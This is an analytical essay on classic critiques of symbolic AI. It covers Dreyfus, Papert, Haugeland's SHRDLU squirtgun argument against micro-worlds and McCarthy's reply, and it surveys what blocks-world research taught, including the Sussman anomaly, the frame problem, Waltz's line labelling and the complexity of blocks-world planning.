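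Papert's most serious charge was that when one method failed, Dreyfus decided that the problem was impossible. For example, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would take to find an item in a long list, and wrote as if it had to check the items one by one. In a list of a million items, this takes half a million checks on average. If the list is alphabetical, a program can find the item in about twenty checks by starting in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating.

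Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the capacity of computers. A task beyond the machines of the 1950s might not be beyond one with a million times their capacity. He joked that Dreyfus's theory had "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". He wanted to ask how well a given computer played chess, not whether computers could play chess at all. Dreyfus had written about chess programs as if nothing had happened since a child beat an unfinished one in 1960, but while his paper was in press, a computer beat Dreyfus.

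Dreyfus had accused the field of stagnating after its early successes. Papert compared artificial intelligence to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, but later engineers worked on specialised problems and could not have built one alone. An amateur who looked only for complete intelligent machines would mistake this specialisation for a lack of progress.

Papert wrote this more than ten years before Dreyfus's essay on micro-worlds, so it does not answer the essay directly. For example, a larger computer would not have helped Winston's program find its own features. Dreyfus also had better evidence of stagnation by then, because he could quote the laboratory's own researchers. Minsky and Papert reported in their 1973 proposal that several people had tried to add to SHRDLU, but that the work "has not gone very far". In 1976, Winston and his colleagues wrote that extending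 such abilities to larger worlds "has not proved straightforward".

These admissions support Dreyfus's view that SHRDLU did not lead to general understanding, but they do not show why. The 1973 proposal blamed the complicated details of Winograd's program, which a better design might have avoided. Papert's warning about judging a problem by one failed method still applies.

### Can rules capture a skill?

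In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert held that intelligence depends on using large amounts of varied knowledge rather than a few general principles. If so, the background SHRDLU lacked was just more knowledge, which somebody could add. They discussed a version of Charniak's birthday story with a kite in place of the top. To understand why Jack would make Janet take the new kite back, a program needs something like the rule that a person who already has one of something does not want another.

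Dreyfus pointed out that this rule is false for dollar bills, cookies and marbles. A programmer could list these exceptions, but the exceptions have exceptions. One cookie is enough if it is three feet across, and a thousand marbles are more than most children can handle, though perhaps not a child who is obsessed with marbles. Every such rule holds only if "everything else is equal", and he argued that nobody can fully explain what this means without adding endless further rules.

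Goldstein and Papert answered that a program could use *frames*, stored descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party. A frame supplies what a story leaves out, and the story has to mention anything unusual. Dreyfus replied that someone writing a story about marbles would not bother to explain that children like to have more than one. A program would also have to recognise which frame to use, since new toys and well-dressed babies might mean a birthday party or a beauty contest.

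This is a good argument against expecting any list of exceptions to be complete. But a program does not need a complete list to understand stories as well as people do, since people also make mistakes. A better rule might also cover many of the exceptions at once. For example, people often want more of a thing if they use it up, as with cookies, or if they need several, as with marbles. This rule would have exceptions too, but perhaps fewer.

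Dreyfus concluded, more radically, that people avoid the endless series because their background understanding is a skill rather than a set of facts or rules. Like swimming, it can be learned by practice, without describing your movements to yourself. When people do need to think about Jack's reaction, they can imagine being given a second kite. Dreyfus conceded that there might be no argument against the opposite view, because he would have to represent a fact in order to offer it as one that couldn't be represented.

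His brother Stuart later supplied what he called "the missing argument", an account of how people acquire skills. Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, illustrated its five stages with driving and chess:

1. A *novice* follows strict rules, such as changing gear when the speedometer reads 10.
2. An *advanced beginner* also responds to less definite signs, such as the sound of a straining engine.
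3. A *competent* driver chooses a goal and attends to what matters for it. When leaving a motorway, this includes the road surface but not the passengers' comfort.
4. A *proficient* driver feels at once that the car is going too fast, but still has to work out what to do.
5. An *expert* does the right thing without working it out. A chess grandmaster may consider only one move.

On this account, asking experts for their rules turns them back into beginners, so a program built from their answers will perform like a beginner. Dreyfus admitted that programs could do very well when someone had decided in advance what was relevant. MYCIN, a 1976 program, used rules to diagnose blood infections and meningitis and to recommend drugs. In 90 per cent of cases, most of the experts on a panel judged its decisions to be the same as their own or just as good. But an experienced doctor still had to tell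 it how seriously ill the patient was.

The five stages describe what it is like to have a skill, and Papert had already objected to this kind of evidence. People cannot feel how their brains work, he wrote, any more than they can see the separate cells of the retina when they look at a blue sky. An expert who is unaware of any rules might be using them unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that this is like saying that people who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones. He was right that an expert need not still use a beginner's rules, but this does not show that the expert uses no rules.

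His predictions about chess also went too far. In 1977, the program CHESS 4.5 looked at about three million positions to choose a move, while a master considered fewer than a hundred and played much better. Dreyfus thought a world champion program was possible in principle, but he expected that in every field where expertise comes from experience, some experts would continue to outperform the best programs. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching an enormous number of positions. Dreyfus may well have been right about how grandmasters choose their moves, but a program could win by choosing them differently.

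By 1992 Dreyfus was convinced that symbolic AI had failed, but he wrote that nobody had proved it impossible. He also welcomed neural networks as an alternative. A computer running a neural network still follows exact rules, but they are rules for adding and multiplying numbers. His claim about skill therefore has to be about rules that an expert could state and recognise, such as the advice to avoid a cramped position in chess, and not about everything a computer can do.

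## What is Haugeland's argument, and does it go through?

Haugeland argues against micro-worlds in about ten pages of *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), largely by imagining what would happen if somebody offered SHRDLU a trade. His argument does not depend on how experts acquire their skills or on whether people follow unconscious rules. The programmer Mark Jason Dominus quoted the main passages in *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026), a post on his blog, The Universe of Discourse.

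### A squirtgun for a big red block

The user offers SHRDLU a squirtgun for a big red block. SHRDLU replies that it doesn't know the word "trade". It can be taught some new words, as Winograd showed by teaching it "steeple" in the middle of a conversation, so the user explains that a "trade" is a free exchange of property. SHRDLU doesn't know "free". The user explains that people do a "free" act willingly, but SHRDLU doesn't know "act". The user says that acts are what people do on purpose, and SHRDLU doesn't know "people". The user gives up and says sorry, I thought you were smarter than you are. SHRDLU replies that it is sorry, but it doesn't know the word "sorry".

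Haugeland invented this conversation, but he stayed close to the way the program worked, even having his user type quotation marks around each new word. The definition of "steeple" used only words already in SHRDLU's vocabulary, but each attempt to define "trade" brings in a word that has nothing to do with blocks, so the conversation moves further from SHRDLU's domain.

A chain of definitions is a weak objection by itself. People who look up a word in a dictionary of a language they don't speak meet the same kind of chain, and people still learn languages. A programmer could also have ended the chain by writing a procedure for "trade" that swapped the owners of two objects, since SHRDLU could already record that the user owned the blue pyramid. SHRDLU would then have answered the offer with "OK".

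But a program with this procedure would accept any offer. It would give up its last block for a squirtgun just like one it already had. Haugeland therefore set aside the small vocabulary and similar shortcomings, writing that to dwell on them is to miss "the fundamental limitation: the micro-world itself".

Haugeland asked his readers to imagine an ordinary answer instead, in which SHRDLU says that it already has a squirtgun but offers two blocks and a pyramid for the user's slimy old frog. He admitted that this answer is childishly simple, then listed the many things it presupposes. The first item is that a second squirtgun would be worth less to SHRDLU than the one it already has.

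This is the rule that Goldstein and Papert wanted for the story about the second kite, and it has the same kind of exceptions. For example, a child who wants a water fight needs a second squirtgun for the other side. The answer also uses "water pistol" for the squirtgun, so whoever gives it has to know that these are the same thing. The frog is not on the table, and the user has not mentioned it. "Slimy" may be an attempt to get the frog for less, like Janet's remark about Bill's ball, or it may be what a child likes about a frog.

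### From one trade to every micro-world

One can set out Haugeland's argument in four steps:

1. Ordinary understanding draws on facts from anywhere. Even a child's trade may depend on what people want, what they already have and what frogs are like.
2. So nobody can draw a non-arbitrary boundary around the facts that a trade may involve. In Haugeland's words, "The world of trading cannot be 'micro.'"
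3. A program in a micro-world succeeds only because its designer has imposed such a boundary anyway.
4. So success inside a micro-world is no step towards ordinary understanding.

A boundary is arbitrary, in this sense, if a programmer drew it for convenience and an ordinary speaker would have no reason to respect it. People who talked about SHRDLU's blocks had to respect it because the program could not handle any other topic. Haugeland thought SHRDLU did so well only because nothing in its domain could call for real understanding. He wrote that the essential questions of artificial intelligence do not come up there because "a micro-world simply eliminates them".

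This matters because the dialogue is so persuasive. *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, a forum post, explains this by pointing out that nearly all language comes from humans, so people find it hard not to see intelligence in a program that says what it assumes "it" to mean. If Haugeland is right, fluent answers are evidence of understanding only when the conversation could also have exposed a lack of it.

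Haugeland wrote that the blocks world approximates a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck". Both have wings and can stay in the air, but improving a paper plane will not produce a duck. The engineer's frictionless spring is an approximation in a stronger sense, because adding friction brings his answers closer to what the actual spring does. Adding more shapes and colours would have made Winograd's blocks world richer, but no closer to a room where children want things and bargain for them.

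The comparison has a limit, though, because a paper plane's usefulness depends on what someone wants to know about ducks. It won't help them learn how a duck finds food, but it might teach them something about how a wing holds up a weight.

### How much does a simple remark take for granted?

Golecki (1996), in *Können Computer denken?* ("Can computers think?"), describes a lesson at a Hamburg school that illustrates how much background a remark can depend on. The teacher wrote a two-line exchange on the board, in which one person asks whether it is half past ten already and another answers, "No, I got it from the machine." The pupils suggested many explanations. In fact the exchange took place at a training seminar for teachers, where the canteen opened at half past ten and everyone took a break. One participant hadn't wanted to wait and walked in with a cup of coffee, which prompted the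 question.

The teacher then asked the pupils to list everything the two people had to know to understand each other. They began with the fact that clocks measure time, then added that people who work together need rules but can apply them flexibly, that coffee helps against tiredness, that other people can see a cup in your hand, and that coffee costs money. After a few attempts and many insistent questions from the teacher, they gave up and declared the task impossible.

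The lesson supports Haugeland's claim that relevant facts can come from anywhere. Nobody could have known from the two lines alone that a question about the time had to do with a canteen. But the lesson does not show that a single remark depends on an unlimited number of facts. Once the pupils knew the situation, a few facts were enough to explain the answer: the canteen sold coffee from half past ten, a machine sold it earlier, and the person who asked could see the cup. The list kept growing because the teacher kept asking for the facts behind each item.

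Golecki also reports a stronger view from the philosopher John Searle, who held that there are indefinitely many background assumptions and that one cannot state any of them without relying on others. Even someone who says "The cat is on the mat" normally assumes gravity, which gives us an up and a down.

However, a program can rely on an assumption without storing it as a statement. SHRDLU had no fact about gravity in its memory, but its rules about where an object could go were enough for it to use "on" correctly in its own world. So people's inability to list their background assumptions is a problem for anyone who hopes to enter them all by hand, but it doesn't show that a program cannot have them.

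Some of the information a listener uses also has fairly clear limits. Winograd listed the kinds of information a reader might use to work out whether "him" refers to a man called Arthur. English grammar has rules about when to say "him" and when to say "himself". "Him" also indicates somebody animate and male. The topic or subject of the previous sentence is the most likely candidate, and a name deep inside a sentence is less likely. These rules are much the same whatever the sentence is about. Only the last kind of information on Winograd's list, knowledge of the world, has no obvious limit.

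Sometimes, though, a reader needs everyday knowledge to tell what a pronoun refers to. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes that cover Haugeland's ideas, gives this example: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." The bathtub may well have been wet too, but readers take "it" to mean the raincoat because only a wet coat would be a good reason to use the bathtub.

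### Can anyone draw a boundary around trading?

Many odd facts could affect a trade. The value of a frog may depend on whether the child's mother allows frogs in the house, or whether the family is going on holiday tomorrow. If a boundary has to include every fact that could ever matter, Haugeland is right that no such boundary exists.

But a boundary can be useful even if it sometimes fails, and people often set one themselves. On a stock exchange, an order specifies a share, a quantity and a price, and computers match buyers with sellers without any information about why somebody is selling. The geologists who used LUNAR asked only about moon rocks because that was what they wanted to know about. These boundaries are not arbitrary in Haugeland's sense, since the people who work within them have their own reasons for doing so.

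Haugeland could reply that a stock exchange works only because people deal with whatever its rules don't cover, such as a trader typing the wrong price. He could add that children in a playroom have no such rules. Both replies are reasonable, and they limit how far one can generalise from an exchange, or from LUNAR, to ordinary conversation.

Haugeland concluded that "The world cannot be decomposed into independent fragments." The word "independent" makes his claim easier to defend, but also less damaging to Minsky and Papert. They never expected the fragments to be independent, since they planned to knit them together.

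In *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), which survives as drafts and notes, McCarthy described a kind of decomposition that allows for this, in which one analyses the parts of a situation separately and then analyses how they interact. He wrote that humans do this all the time, but that nobody had worked out how to make a program do it.

The same notes give an example from draughts (checkers) that shows how this might work. A king can hold two of the opponent's ordinary pieces against the edge of the board, so that neither can advance without being lost. This makes little difference until both sides have turned their remaining pieces into kings. The player with the trapped pieces then has one fewer piece than the opponent on the rest of the board, which is enough to lose the game.

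In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that learned how much weight to give features such as the number of kings. It did not detect this danger, because the harm might come 30 moves later. A person can study the edge of the board separately, conclude that one side will be a piece short, and carry only that conclusion over to the rest of the game.

The two parts of the board interact, but in a simple way. Nobody knows how much of common sense is like this. If the fifteen kinds of knowledge on Minsky and Papert's list for Janet's story interacted only in pairs, a programmer would have 105 interactions to consider. If every group of two or more had its own interaction, there would be 32,752. Dividing up knowledge saves work only if most groups of three or more add nothing new, and Haugeland's example does not show whether this is the case.

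McCarthy thought that decomposition was essential in go, and that this was why there were no good go programs yet. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. It combined search with neural networks trained on a huge number of positions, and nobody had written a procedure for dividing the board into parts. A programmer therefore does not always have to solve the decomposition problem in advance, even where human players depend on decomposition.

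### Did SHRDLU succeed only because of its boundary?

Much of SHRDLU's success did depend on the limits of its micro-world. Beyond its simulated tabletop, it could not have treated a failed search as proof that an object did not exist, and it could not have ignored the user's purposes.

The grammar is different, because SHRDLU's procedures for "and" and "one" would handle "a big red bus and a little one" as well as they handled phrases about blocks. Haugeland's word "only" is therefore too strong, even for SHRDLU.

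Haugeland's claim that a micro-world eliminates the essential questions also fits some blocks worlds better than others. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky recalled how his laboratory tried to make a robot with an eye and a hand work with blocks. The group had to write programs that checked at every step whether the robot's plan had worked. They found that many everyday problems were much more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard.

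In that case, a small domain exposed difficulties that researchers had underestimated, because the robot's real hand and the real blocks did not always behave as the plan required. Winograd's simulated blocks could do only what his procedures allowed, so Haugeland's criticism is stronger against the simulation than against research with blocks in general.

### What follows from the squirtgun

People might use Haugeland's example to support three different claims. The weakest is that SHRDLU lacked common sense. A stronger one is that nobody can divide everyday knowledge into separate domains. The strongest is that nothing researchers learn in a separate domain carries over to the world outside it.

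The example is enough to show that SHRDLU lacked common sense. Although the conversation is imaginary, the program had no information about trading, people or what anybody wants. Minsky and Papert, who had warned readers that the program's subject was narrow, would have accepted this.

The squirtgun example is much weaker evidence that knowledge cannot be divided. It shows a program with only one domain failing, but Minsky and Papert planned to connect several, and the failure of one isolated domain tells us little about what several connected ones could do. To support this bolder claim, Haugeland would need either evidence that a serious attempt to connect domains had failed, or an argument that every such attempt must fail.

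Haugeland's boldest claim does not follow. Even if nobody can divide common sense into separate domains, a method developed in a blocks world may still be useful elsewhere, as SHRDLU's treatment of the word "one" seems to be.

Haugeland's verdict on Winograd is hard to reconcile with the boldest claim. He wrote that he intended no criticism of Winograd or his colleagues, who had followed a plausible line of research and made "an important scientific discovery", though not quite the one they expected. They discovered that the world does not divide into independent fragments. If that was a discovery, researchers learned something about the whole world by studying a few micro-worlds.

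He could answer that they learned it from the failure of their method, not from anything that worked inside a program. This distinction is fair, and it means that a micro-world can be a good experiment without being part of a future intelligent machine.

But "discovery" may be too generous. Researchers had barely begun to join micro-worlds together, so they had not properly tested whether the plan would work. By 1985 there were good reasons to doubt that common sense was decomposable, and SHRDLU was one of them, but it did not demonstrate that the doubt was correct.

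### Why half the knowledge can look like none

Haugeland concludes that success in a micro-world is "no step", but it might be real progress towards common sense that is very hard to see. Haugeland gave no figures, so the following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that an exchange requires 20 separate items of background knowledge, and that it fails if even one is missing. Suppose also that a system has each item with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of success is then

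$$p^{20}.$$

If $p$ is 0.95, the system succeeds about 36 per cent of the time. If $p$ is 0.999, it succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. The table shows how this changes for shorter and longer lists:

| Chance of having each item | Exchange needs 5 items | Exchange needs 20 items | Exchange needs 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | practically 0% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 8% |
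| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

If a team adds knowledge piece by piece, then when they have half of it, their program will get through about one 20-item exchange in a million. Anyone who tested it would conclude that the work had led nowhere, although it was half done. Raising coverage from 0.9 to 0.999 then takes the program from failing most of the time to almost never failing. So one would expect a long period without visible success whether piecemeal coverage was hopeless or merely incomplete.

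The team can't tell from its results which situation it is in. The last items may also be the hardest to write down, because people tend to think of the common ones first.

The calculation leaves out two things. First, gaps in knowledge tend to cluster by subject. SHRDLU had nearly everything it needed to discuss where a block was and almost nothing it needed to discuss people, so an average over both subjects would mean very little. Second, a missing item need not ruin a conversation, since a child who has never heard of a squirtgun can ask what it is. If asking recovers half of the missing items, a system that starts at 0.95 has an effective probability of 0.975 per item and succeeds about 60 per cent of the time.

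Haugeland's claim about boundaries is compatible with the bottom row of the table. A system with 99.9 per cent of the relevant items could have gaps anywhere, so nobody could draw a line around the subjects it handles, but it would still get through 98 in 100 of these exchanges. The lack of a boundary therefore does not rule out broad coverage, whether or not Minsky and Papert were right that common sense is large but not endless. The Universe of Discourse reported that by 2026 a language model could give a sensible answer to the squirtgun offer.

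The same numbers also support part of Haugeland's argument. Inside a micro-world, the designer chooses which items an exchange may require and supplies all of them, so the probability is 1 for every item and the program can succeed every time. This perfect score is not evidence about the probability for items the designer did not choose.

### Would all the facts be enough?

Haugeland also had objections that more facts would not answer. The notes from Lancaster University retell one of his examples, in which a man called Khoja looks down a well one evening, sees the moon in it, and decides to get it out. He lowers a hook on a rope, and the hook catches on a rock. He pulls until it comes loose and he falls on his back. From there he sees the moon in the sky and is proud, thinking he has put it back.

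Most readers know that water reflects the moon and that a hook can get stuck. To get the joke, they also have to keep track of what is happening and what Khoja thinks is happening, and notice that an accident has convinced him that he succeeded. The notes call this "situation holism", and it is an objection to a program that only looks up facts one at a time. But Minsky and Papert had already seen that a program needs more than that, since they wanted one to model what Bill would think of Janet's offer.

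A more far-reaching objection, "existential holism", is that computers have no sense of a self that an experience could enlarge or diminish. In Haugeland's words, they "don't give a damn". SHRDLU had no use for a squirtgun and lost nothing by giving up a block, whereas a child offers two blocks and a pyramid because the child wants the frog.

Künzel (2004), in *PSI lernt sprechen* ("PSI learns to speak"), also saw SHRDLU's lack of motivation, emotions and plans of its own as a limit. She thought that a program that processes language needs all of these, along with a world of its own. In her dissertation, she gave some language to PSI, a simulated agent with needs such as water. People worked with PSI on a simulated island, repairing channels and collecting gold nuggets.

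PSI complicates Haugeland's position because it shows that the objection about caring is separate from the objection about boundaries. If PSI's simulated need for water counts as caring about something, a designer can put caring into a micro-world. If it doesn't count, giving the program every fact in the world would not make it care either.

It is also unclear how much a listener has to care. An interpreter can follow a negotiation without wanting anything that either side offers. Haugeland could say that the interpreter understands the negotiators because she has wanted other things. But he would then need some reason to think that a system could not learn the same thing from what people say and do.

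### McCarthy's review

McCarthy called Haugeland's book excellent, praising its fairness and its account of how artificial intelligence connects with older questions in philosophy. In the February draft of *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he wrote that Haugeland had got the book's main idea, the "very idea", essentially correct, but by March he had decided that Haugeland had got it wrong.

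McCarthy thought Haugeland treated artificial intelligence as a branch of biology, meaning the study of how people think. He saw it as a branch of computer science, concerned with how a machine should choose actions to achieve its goals with limited information and computing power. On this view, a program can succeed without bargaining like a child. He also criticised Haugeland for leaving out expert systems, which apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow subject. Haugeland had done so because they were not meant to explain the mind. Haugeland's argument is therefore about human understanding, and it does not show that a narrow program cannot be useful.

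McCarthy's other complaint, which has more to do with boundaries, was that Haugeland should have discussed mathematical logic as a way to represent what a machine knows. People can use a fact they learned from someone long dead who had no idea how they would use it. McCarthy hoped that logic would let machines do the same, because a statement in logic is not tied to any one procedure. He wanted somebody to be able to tell Samuel's program about the trapped pieces without knowing how the program worked. Otherwise, he wrote, teaching it would be like "education by brain surgery".

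SHRDLU allowed something like this with "steeple", but adding "next to" would have required changing the program itself. McCarthy's proposal might therefore fix a real weakness of closed domains. But it faces Minsky and Papert's old complaint that theorem provers get lost in long lists of facts. McCarthy and Haugeland agreed about the difficulty. McCarthy wrote that artificial intelligence is relevant when a situation is open-ended, so that it must be possible to add new ideas at any time.

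Haugeland and McCarthy disagreed about whether small domains could help. In a note on page 194 of Haugeland's book, in the discussion of micro-worlds, McCarthy wrote that there was a lot more to learn from them, "even from chess", and added the word "Drosophila".

Geneticists learned a great deal about inheritance in animals from the fruit fly, Drosophila, because it breeds quickly and passes on its genes in much the same way as larger species. A fruit fly is no more like a duck than a paper plane is, but fruit flies and ducks share the mechanism that geneticists wanted to understand. Haugeland's example only tests which subjects SHRDLU could talk about, so it cannot show that the blocks world and everyday life share no such mechanism.

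## What has the blocks world taught that holds outside it?

One way to test McCarthy's comparison with the fruit fly is to ask what researchers learned from blocks that turned out to be true of other things. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux call the blocks world by far the most common example in planning research since the 1960s, though they admit that it has little direct practical significance. In 1997 they defended studying it on the grounds that researchers need to find out why planning is hard, not just complain that it is, and that clear, artificial problems are a good place to look.

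Some results from the blocks world are methods that people now use on other problems. Others are difficulties that researchers studied with blocks and then met elsewhere. Since 2022 many results have been test scores, which need more careful interpretation because a high score may show only that a system can stack blocks.

### Two goals that undo each other

In the early 1970s Gerald Sussman, who had helped to build Micro-Planner, was working on HACKER, a program that wrote short programs for stacking blocks and then debugged them. In *Progress Report*, Sussman (1973) described asking HACKER for a tower with A on B and B on C. HACKER took the goals in that order, so it put A on B first and then could not move B because A was on top of it. It had marked "A on B" as finished and protected, so trying to take A off produced an error. HACKER traced the error to the order of the goals, swapped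 them and got a correct program.

The swap is enough if all three blocks start on the table. Suppose instead that C starts on top of A, with B beside them. The goals are the same, but a program that finishes one before starting the other now wastes moves whichever it chooses:

| Order of work | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "A on B" first | C to table, A to B, A to table, B to C, A to B | 5 |
| "B on C" first | B to C, B to table, C to table, A to B, A to table, B to C, A to B | 7 |
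| Shortest plan | C to table, B to C, A to B | 3 |

In the first row, the program achieves "A on B" with its second move and has to undo it with its third. In the second row, it puts B on C first, which buries A under two blocks, so it has to take B off again. This problem is called the *Sussman anomaly*, although *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) credits a colleague, Allen Brown, with proposing it.

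HACKER relied on the linear assumption, that a program can achieve its goals one after another in any order. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, a chapter of an artificial intelligence handbook, called this an important rule of thumb. Ten steps have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a program with no information about the right one may as well pick an order and repair it. But swapping the goals cannot repair the anomaly, because the shortest plan starts work on "A on B", interrupts it to achieve "B on C", and then returns to "A on B".

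Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, proposed that a program should leave steps unordered until it has a reason to order them. With the three blocks, it finds two reasons:

1. Putting B on C covers C, but C has to be clear when the arm lifts it off A. So C must go to the table before B goes onto C.
2. Putting A on B covers B, but B has to be clear when the arm moves it to C. So B must go onto C before A goes onto B.

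Together these give the three-move plan, and the program never has to commit itself to a wrong order.

The same conflicts occur in ordinary work. Cohen gave the example of building a house, where the electrical wiring has to go in before the inner walls get in the way. Tate (1977), in *Generating Project Networks*, built on Sacerdoti's idea to help people draw up networks of jobs for scheduling large projects. Such a plan should leave the order of jobs open wherever it can, so that two jobs can be done at the same time. Tate's planner, NONLIN, later handled house building and the overhaul of electricity turbines.

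So both the difficulty and a method for dealing with it carried over. But the method needs a list of what each step requires and what it spoils. For blocks, a programmer can write this list in a few lines. In another of Cohen's examples, somebody has to paint a ladder and a ceiling, and should paint the ceiling first because nobody can stand on a freshly painted ladder. Cohen pointed out that a problem may not mention this, so the planner has to infer it. Sacerdoti's method can't resolve the conflict until something else supplies that fact.

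### What a moved block leaves unchanged

Another difficulty is stating in logic what an action does not change. It arises with even a single move, and John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the *frame problem* in 1969.

Write $\text{on}(x,y,s)$ for "x is on y in situation s", and $\text{do}(a,s)$ for the situation that results from doing action a in s. A rule for moving a block is easy to write. If b and y are clear in s, then

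$$\text{on}(b,\,y,\,\text{do}(\text{move}(b,y),\,s)).$$

Now suppose that block E was on block F, at the other end of the table, before b was moved. E is obviously still there afterwards, but that does not follow from this rule, which mentions only b and y. The programmer has to add a rule that every block other than b stays where it was, another that moving b changes no colours, and another that it changes no owners. With 20 kinds of action and 50 kinds of fact, there could be 1,000 such rules, nearly all of them for facts that the action does not change.

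Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson avoided most of this in 1971 with STRIPS, a planner they wrote at the Stanford Research Institute. Each action in STRIPS lists the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts to add and the facts to delete. To move b from block x to block y, the program deletes "b is on x" and "y is clear", adds "b is on y" and "x is clear", and leaves every other fact unchanged. SHRDLU's procedures updated its memory in much the same way. Most planners today take their problems in PDDL, a language that grew out of the STRIPS format.

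Logicians took longer to get the same economy without leaving logic. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to write one rule for each kind of fact. For "on", the rule is

$$\text{on}(x,y,\text{do}(a,s)) \iff a=\text{move}(x,y)\ \lor\ \big(\text{on}(x,y,s)\ \land\ \neg\exists z\,[a=\text{move}(x,z)\land z\neq y]\big).$$

In words, x is on y after an action if the action put it there, or if it was there before and the action did not put it somewhere else. The programmer in the example now needs about 50 rules instead of 1,000.

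The frame problem arises outside the blocks world too. A program that schedules hospital operations or moves money between accounts needs some way to assume that most things stay as they were, and the STRIPS format also works there. Blocks were useful because they made the gap between the logic and common sense obvious.

But the standard blocks world leaves out a harder part of the frame problem. The arm may lift only a block with nothing on top, so nothing else moves with it. If the arm could lift a tray, everything on the tray would move too, and a programmer couldn't list the changes without knowing what was on it. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor used "frame problem" for a much larger question: how does anyone know which of their beliefs to reconsider after an event? For example, taking a block from a child may change the child's mood, the noise in the room and the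 plans for the afternoon. The STRIPS format doesn't help here, because someone must already have listed what each action changes.

### How Waltz made use of shadows

The camera work at MIT produced a method that spread even further. Cracks and shadows had cluttered Minsky and Papert's picture of three white cubes. David Waltz, a student in the laboratory, showed in his 1972 thesis that a program could use such details as evidence about the scene.

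He built on work that David Huffman and Maxwell Clowes had published separately the year before. They labelled each line in a drawing as a *convex* edge (like the outer edge of a box), a *concave* edge (like the line where a wall meets the floor), or a *boundary* (where an object hides whatever is behind it). A boundary has two possible labels, depending on which side the object is on, so there are four labels in all.

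If exactly three flat faces meet at every corner, most combinations of labels cannot occur:

| Where lines meet | Conceivable labellings | Physically possible |
|---|---|---|
| L (two lines) | 16 | 6 |
| Arrow (three lines, all within a half-turn) | 64 | 3 |
| Fork (three lines, spread all round) | 64 | 5 |
| T (one line ending against another) | 64 | 4 |

A drawing of a single cube, seen from above one corner, has a fork in the middle and three arrows and three Ls around the outside. If each junction is considered separately, the drawing can be labelled in 5 × 3³ × 6³ = 29,160 ways. But each line runs between two junctions and must have the same label at both ends, which rules out nearly all of them. If we know that the cube is hanging in the air, its whole outline is a boundary. Only one of the three labellings for an arrow has boundaries on both outer lines, and it makes the middle line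 convex. All three lines into the fork are therefore convex, which is one of the fork's five possible labellings. This leaves one labelling for the whole drawing, found without trying the other 29,159.

Waltz's program did this by elimination. It gave each junction every possible labelling, then crossed out any that matched none of the labellings remaining at a neighbouring junction. Each deletion could make others necessary, so the program kept going around the drawing until nothing changed.

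He also added labels for cracks, shadows and the lighting of each surface, bringing the total to more than 50. The extra labels made drawings less ambiguous, because the number of conceivable combinations grew much faster than the number of possible ones. About 3 in 64 labellings of an arrow had been possible before, compared with roughly 70 in 125,000 afterwards. The elimination therefore usually left one interpretation or very few.

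In 1977 Alan Mackworth described the procedure in general terms that don't depend on drawings. It applies to a set of unknowns, each with a list of possible values, and constraints on which values can go together. Many people use it by hand to solve a sudoku, crossing out digits in one square because of what is in another and then finding that this settles a third. Programs use it to draw up timetables and staff rosters, and combine it with backtracking when elimination alone doesn't finish the job.

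The method spread much further than the work on drawings. Huffman and Clowes's labels apply to clean drawings of solids with flat faces. In a photograph of a kitchen, lines have gaps and most objects are curved. Present-day systems learn to recognise objects in photographs from examples, and adding more labels to Waltz's program could not have turned it into such a system, much as Haugeland would have predicted. But the method itself is now used to schedule nurses, so Haugeland's comparison with a paper plane fits it poorly.

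### Where the difficulty of stacking blocks lies

Planning researchers had used the blocks world for about twenty years before anyone proved how hard it was to plan in. Gupta and Nau asked several prominent colleagues whether it was difficult to find the shortest plan for a fully specified arrangement of blocks. Some thought it was obviously easy and others obviously hard.

Finding *some* plan is easy, because a program can move every block to the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block, and the planning time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

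A slightly more careful version leaves alone the blocks that are already in their final places. If $m$ is the number of blocks and $q$ the number already in place, then any plan has to move each of the other $m-q$ blocks at least once. The careful version moves each of them at most twice, so

$$m-q\ \le\ \text{shortest plan}\ \le\ \text{careful version}\ \le\ 2(m-q),$$

and the careful version is never more than twice as long as the best plan. This guarantee does not cover a program that really clears everything. If only the top block of a tower of 100 is wrong, that program could make nearly 200 moves where one or two would do.

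Finding the *shortest* plan, on the other hand, is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast method for it would also provide a fast method for a huge family of other problems, including many in routing and scheduling, for which nobody has found one. Gupta and Nau traced the difficulty to what they called *deadlocks*. In the smallest interesting case, A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Each block is sitting on the other's destination, so one of them has to make an extra trip to the table, and the shortest plan has three moves. In general, the length of the shortest plan is

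$$m-q+r,$$

where $r$ is the smallest number of extra trips that will break all the deadlocks.

Moving one block to the table can break several deadlocks at once, but choosing the block that breaks the most doesn't always give the shortest plan. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, moving block J to the table breaks three deadlocks, while moving A, D or G breaks only two each. Every plan that moves J to the table takes at least 16 moves. The best plan takes 15, because the program has to move A, D and G anyway, and this also frees J. With many overlapping deadlocks, every known method has to consider an enormous number of combinations in the worst case.

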